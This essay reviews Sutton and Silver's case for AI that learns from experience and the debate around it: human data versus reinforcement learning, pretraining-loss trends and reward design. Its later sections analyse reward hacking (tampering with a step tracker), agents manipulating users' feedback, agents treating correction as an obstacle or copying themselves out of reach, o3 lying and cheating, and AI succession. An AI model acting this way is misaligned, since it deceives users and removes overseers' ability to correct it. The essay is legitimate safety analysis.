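Sutton's objections go beyond the supply of text. A language model learns what a person said in a given situation, so in his view it can predict what people would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that a model, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton did not count this as a real prediction, because nothing in the model changes if the user responds differently.

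Sutton also said that language models have no goal. Predicting the next word does not affect the world, and in ordinary conversation the model has no way to find out what it should have said. Prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, which an agent can later check. Sutton argued that human text cannot provide prior knowledge if there is no truth to check it against. He therefore rejected starting with a language model and adding experience later.

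This argument is stronger against a model that has only learned to predict text than against one that has also had reinforcement learning, which gives it a goal. Patel mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This reply may limit how far the example extends, but in making it Sutton concedes that a language model can pursue a goal in at least one field.

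Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel thought children begin by imitating adults, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic are too complicated for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted Henrich's point but called such learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He thought understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right about how animals learn, an engineer could have good reasons to start an AI system with a different kind of learning.

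In October 2025, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other and work well together. In his view, a model of how people behave can help an agent learn a true model of the world, because it gives the agent reasonable things to try. He borrowed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which is finite but which an economy may need to reach the stage where it can build something better.

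Karpathy accepted that language models fall short of the essay's ideal but defended them on practical grounds. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already supplied much of that ability. An agent that started with random settings would only twitch. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they have the internet, and Karpathy called training on its text "our crappy evolution". In an interview that October, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, he said the resulting model is closer to a ghost or spirit than to an animal because it comes from imitating people.

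Sutton had a partial answer to the problem of starting from nothing. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world afresh, but a digital agent could learn once and its successors could start with a copy. He thought this would save far more than learning from people would. However, copying does not help the first agent, which is the one Karpathy was concerned with.

The central disagreement is about whether a human starting point does lasting harm. Sutton conceded that it need not, but said that in practice it always had. He guessed, as in his essay, that researchers become too committed to it. This is a prediction about how researchers behave, and it may not hold at companies that put heavy effort into reinforcement learning. The Go programs only modestly support the claim of lasting harm, since AlphaGo Master became very strong from a human starting point. Sutton described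 the Bitter Lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

Sutton was also more accommodating in his joint paper with Silver than in the interview. Silver and Sutton wanted to combine the breadth made possible by human data with the ability to discover new knowledge, and their best recent example had started with human proofs. They also accepted that an agent can learn without changing its weights, by adapting within its context, the text and other information it is currently processing. Patel had suggested that language models already do this to some degree. In the interview, Sutton said that in continual learning such information goes into the weights.

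### Has progress from human data slowed?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record that allows a partial test of the 2025 claim. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well successive models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

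L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which was kept out of their training. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after.

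*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. This fits Silver and Sutton's claim that progress was slowing. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so whatever had slowed progress was not a permanent limit.

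OpenAI's loss may have stayed fairly flat before 2026 for reasons other than a shortage of human text. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the flat period reflects one company's difficulties, and the steep fall that followed may be a temporary catch-up. Anthropic's figures support this explanation. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but not their levels.

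METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the test sample was small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the scores. More importantly for Silver and Sutton's claim, the loss measures how well a model predicts and does not show where its training data came from, so a model trained partly on machine-generated text could also have a lower loss.

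Better use of human text accounted for much of the earlier progress, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly known model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. Better data cut the computation needed to reach the same score on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

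The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025, researchers were using the whole web and training classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. They were finding more good data on the same internet, when they had seemed to be running short of it. Patel and Han warned that careful selection may matter less for large models, and they did not test whether machine-generated text can extend the supply. Their result therefore cannot explain the faster progress of 2026.

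Pretraining is also only one source of a model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of capabilities as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Pretraining loss therefore does not measure the kind of progress that Silver and Sutton hoped for.

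Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this other contribution in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well after pretraining, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, roughly half the speed of progress comes from everything that follows pretraining, with reinforcement learning one cause among several. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

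Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration whose causes are similarly hard to separate. The acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models that write out their reasoning and use more computation to answer. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allowed a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. If that explains the difference, the gains from reinforcement learning may be concentrated in the kinds of task that developers choose to train on.

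Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit because he thinks the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) similarly describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge. These views support Patel and Karpathy's case for human text as a starting point. They are also compatible with the 2025 prediction that experience would become more important, though the statement that progress from human data was slowing now looks premature.

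OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 bears on the other half of the argument, that existing data cannot contain new discoveries. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The disproof was new to mathematics, so no model could have copied it from a book. OpenAI found it while evaluating an unreleased model, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). We can't tell from this how much of the model's ability came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning. The disproof shows that an AI system can go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, where Sutton thought the task was mostly computation, but it doesn't show whether the same approach would work as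 well for discoveries that require experiments.

### A simulated world or the real one

Silver and Sutton have each taken the argument further in their own companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a "superlearner" that uses no human data, a stricter goal than AlphaProof's and closer to AlphaGo Zero's. An agent that learns only from experience needs a source of it. Silver's best-known successes came in games and formal mathematics, where a computer can generate experience quickly and cheaply.

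Sutton's Oak Lab, founded in July 2026, aims to build agents that keep learning in the real world. Sutton argues that the world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance, which he calls the big world hypothesis. He gave Patel the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients and what they like, "as opposed to what average people like". A language model that knows a great deal about people in general would still have to learn these things on the job.

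The same reasoning counts against simulations, which Sutton regards as tiny compared with the world. A simulated office contains only the clients its designers thought to include. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". This goes further than his joint paper with Silver, where the two objected only to static ways of generating such data. A simulator that gets harder as the agent improves would meet that objection but still leave out most of the world.

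Silver and Sutton had also seen a limit to simulation in 2025, writing that earlier reinforcement learning agents had mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but had not progressed to the open-ended problems of real life. Yet they expected simulators to remain useful, and described a science agent that develops its own simulations and tests materials in them before suggesting real experiments. In practice, the two men may therefore differ only in emphasis, over how much an agent can learn before it has to act in the real world.

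The tracking experiment in Alberta gives Sutton's position some support, since continual adaptation helped even on a tiny Go board, and the real world is vastly larger. But the tracking player got its experience from simulated games, so continual learning and simulation can work together when the simulator is accurate.

The size of the world is also a problem for learning from experience. If each agent can see only a small part of it, then each needs some way to benefit from what others have learned. Human text is one second-hand record of that knowledge. Sutton would prefer agents to share what they have learned directly, but he told Patel that knowledge brought in from outside could change an agent's mind in ways that destroy it.

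Real experience is also slow. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, no matter how good the AI that designed it. An agent that has to wait for patients to recover learns far more slowly than one that plays Go against itself.

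## Reward as the source of abilities and goals

To learn from experience, an agent needs a reward, which is some measure of which results are better. In Go this is easy because the rules determine who won, but for a health assistant or a household robot, someone has to choose the reward. In 2021 Silver and Sutton argued that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence if the agent's environment is rich enough. In 2025 they proposed a way to choose rewards so that such an agent would do what its users want.

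### One goal, many abilities

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Sutton and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", that is, as means to maximising reward.

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead animals that might steal the nuts. The paper's other main example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional human inspection. The robot has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones despite glare and clutter. Understanding language can help it predict messes from what people say, and social skill helps it persuade young children to make less mess. Nobody has to give either agent perception,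 memory or language as a separate goal.

Silver and colleagues thought that the choice of reward might not matter much. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even build a company. Their evidence came mainly from games. Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and then struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these together from a reward for winning.

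Part of this argument is true almost by definition. If an environment requires memory, an agent that gets the most possible reward must have memory. The conjecture that trial and error can produce such an agent could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They also accepted that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, which is close to Karpathy's point about the zebra. They count reproductive success as one possible reward, so evolution fits their hypothesis, but evolution needed an enormous amount of experience.

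*Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the hypothesis more completely. It argues that reward maximisation does not explain what we observe and is not a helpful framework for studying intelligence. It also points to critics who connect the hypothesis with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already answered that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use an internal state, such as a memory of past events.

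Another worry is that the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy, because every behaviour maximises some reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this and said they meant the stronger claim that abilities will arise from rewards that nobody designed to produce them. AlphaZero meets this standard, but only within board games.

### What a single number can express

It is easy to confuse three claims about reward:

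1. A reward can express any goal. Sutton had proposed this earlier, as the "reward hypothesis".
2. An agent that maximises a reward in a rich environment can become generally intelligent. This is the claim of *Reward is enough*.
3. People can choose a reward that makes an agent do what they want. Silver and Sutton turned to this in 2025.

Some of the best-known objections apply only to the reward hypothesis. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues showed that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both, whether left or right. The two matching routes, left-left and right-right, together use each of the four possible turns once. So do the two mixed routes, so both pairs have the same combined reward. A Markov reward therefore cannot rank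 both matching routes above both mixed ones.

The designer can solve this problem by letting the reward depend on the earlier turn. Silver and colleagues' definition allows this, because it describes the reward as a signal from an environment that can depend on the whole history. Abel's result therefore limits a common type of reward more than it limits Sutton's hypothesis, but the designer still has to know which parts of the past matter.

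Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), worked out what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the consequence that a reward cannot express goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, someone choosing between two careers may find neither better, even after a small pay rise in one. A single number cannot represent this preference, because it has to rank one career higher or make them equal, and if they are equal, any pay rise that matters at all must settle the choice.

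None of this refutes *Reward is enough*. A squirrel could become clever in pursuit of food even if no reward could express a person's feelings about two careers. Bowling and colleagues also distinguished the two hypotheses and examined only Sutton's earlier one.

Vamplew and colleagues addressed the claim about intelligence in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They argued that intelligence includes weighing conflicting objectives, and that an agent will not necessarily learn to do this well by maximising a scalar reward, which is a single number. They preferred a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had already written that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

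Fixed weights can still miss a good compromise. Suppose one plan scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always gets at least 0.5, while the compromise gets 0.4. A scalar equal to the lower of the two scores would pick the compromise, so the problem here is the weighted sum, not the use of a single number. The designer still has to know in advance what kind of compromise people want. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with Vamplew about the limits of a scalar but warns that other kinds of reward are complex to design and have their own problems.

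Vamplew and colleagues also argued that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, using one would greatly increase the chance of harm once the system was put to use. The pebble collector shows why safety is a separate question from whether reward can produce intelligence. If almost any reward can do so, then an agent's intelligence is very weak evidence about whether its goal is good.

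### Rewards from measured results

Developers often train language models with rewards based on human judgement. A person reads a model's answer and rates it, usually before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that this limits what an agent can learn, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They wanted grounded rewards, which come from the measured consequences of an action. A report from someone who has eaten a cake is grounded in this sense, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe. Other possible signals include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits and the strength of a new material.

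Silver and Sutton accepted that an agent pursuing one such signal would not be a general assistant that users could direct, so they sketched a two-level scheme. At the lower level, a neural network selects and combines measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the agent maximises that reward. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network combines the signals. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

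A simple invented example shows how this might work. A fitness agent receives scores between 0 and 1 for the user's steps and sleep, and computes its reward as

r = w × steps + (1 − w) × sleep

where w is the weight on steps. It starts with w = 0.5 and compares two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.4 | Reward at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: occasional reminders | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
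| B: constant nagging | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The agent picks plan B. The user objects, and the network lowers w, the weight on steps. The agent switches to plan A only if 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) is greater than 1.0w + 0.5(1 − w), which requires w to be below one third. If the first complaint lowers w only to 0.4, the agent still picks plan B and keeps nagging, so the user has to complain again.

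The example also required several decisions that Silver and Sutton left open. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, asks which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should change what an agent has already learned. Silver and Sutton presented their scheme only as one possible approach.

### When the agent can influence the feedback

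Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will be based on reinforcement learning, but thought their plan for controlling it would fail. Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives. He began with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course.

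The fitness agent could do something similar. Byrnes suggested that it might attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Call this plan C, and suppose it scores 1.0 for steps and 0.7 for sleep, which gives a reward of 0.85 at equal weights. Plan C beats the reminders whenever steps count at all and beats the nagging whenever sleep counts at all. No choice of weights makes either honest plan the winner, so adjusting the weights cannot solve the problem. Byrnes made the same point about a reward with 100 adjustable signals. A sophisticated method of choosing among the combinations does not help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour.

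Silver and Sutton could reply that their neural network takes in all of the agent's interactions, so it could learn to ignore steps recorded by shaking the tracker. But first the user would have to notice the trick and complain. Byrnes objects to relying on this feedback because, if a satisfied user means more reward, the agent can gain by pressuring or manipulating the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton noted that one could treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which would give the agent this incentive directly.

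In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues treat people as part of the agent's environment and expect an agent to get more reward if it can influence them. They add that some environments will call for bluffing or hiding information. An agent that can persuade people to collect pebbles could probably also persuade a user not to complain.

Byrnes accepts that developers can usually correct today's agents. They see what an agent does, switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to stop working once agents can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its developers could not reach.

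Byrnes also argued that a good reward does not guarantee a good goal. An agent usually uses its learned value function to choose between plans, and that function may be wrong about situations the agent has never met. The reward corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, when it may be too late. He compared this to people who refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they already value not being addicted.

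One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This reduces the incentive to gather money or power for later, but it also gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton wanted. Another is to let a second learning system judge the results. Byrnes thought this would change the form of the reward hacking without ending it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a June 2025 follow-up, he explained that designers write a reward function in code, not natural language, so they cannot simply tell the agent what they mean.

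In 2025, people found that OpenAI's o3 lied and cheated, and many called this reward hacking. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, disagreed with the label because a model in ordinary use gets no reward. The model may have learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards in training, but he said nobody outside the company knew whether this had happened. He expected companies to fix the problem with ordinary methods. A commenter on his earlier post expected such fixes to work in the cases developers test but fail in more extreme ones. Another commenter suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build much more capable agents, in which case progress in capabilities would produce some of the tools for safety.

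Silver and Sutton wrote that learning from experience would increase some risks and that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They accepted that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret.

Silver and Sutton also expected some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, whereas a fixed system could not. People could also correct a bad reward step by step. In the standard example of an agent told to make paperclips, they suggested that signs of human concern could change the agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. This is reasonable for mistakes that develop slowly and that people can see. It does not answer Byrnes, who worries about an agent that hides its mistakes or controls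 the signs of human concern.

The remaining benefit is that physical experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. This does not depend on the agent's goals, so Byrnes's objection does not apply to it. But it offers little protection where an agent can learn from code, mathematics or simulations.

Byrnes thought that a safe reward function probably exists but nobody had found one. He gave examples and challenged others to write down a reward he could not exploit, but his argument doesn't prove that every reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme would be dangerous. The disagreement is mainly about whether people can keep correcting an agent as it becomes more capable than they are.

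### Succession and human well-being

The joint paper says little about who should hold power once AI surpasses people, but Sutton discussed this in his 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that succession from humans to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority decides what humanity does, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

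Sutton sees the design of minds as a major step in the history of the universe. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. The Alberta research institute Amii published his 2025 talk on the subject as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). He told Patel that people can choose to regard these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. He was open to teaching AI good principles, as parents teach children, and thought it very important that any change be voluntary.

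Even if the most intelligent beings do gain power, as the fourth step of Sutton's argument claims, they may not treat everyone else well, and those who lose power may not have agreed to it. Sutton is sceptical of such fears. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat is a property of AI or "something we are putting on them, as the other". Byrnes replied that we can reason about how future agents will behave from their algorithms and rewards, as Sutton does when he predicts what they will be able to do. He also thought Sutton was overlooking the option of building superintelligence that cares about people. Sutton has denied that he is arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes accepts this.

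Silver describes the purpose of AI as discovery and human benefit. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. One of its investors, in Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, expects the system to rediscover and then surpass humanity's greatest inventions, including language and mathematics. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, emphasises advances in science and technology.

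Silver has supported the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes at length, Silver imagined a system whose goal is "to support human well-being" and which changes course when people show distress. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. He thought such a system might be safer than today's AI because it could adapt.

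Byrnes's argument is especially relevant to Silver's company because the company plans to use no human data. He thinks language models seem fairly kind mainly because they learned from people's writing, and that an agent trained only by reinforcement learning would not inherit that kindness. Such an agent could still learn from human feedback, since Silver and Sutton count a user's reactions as experience. But an agent trained in a simulation without people would have no human distress to learn from until someone introduced it.
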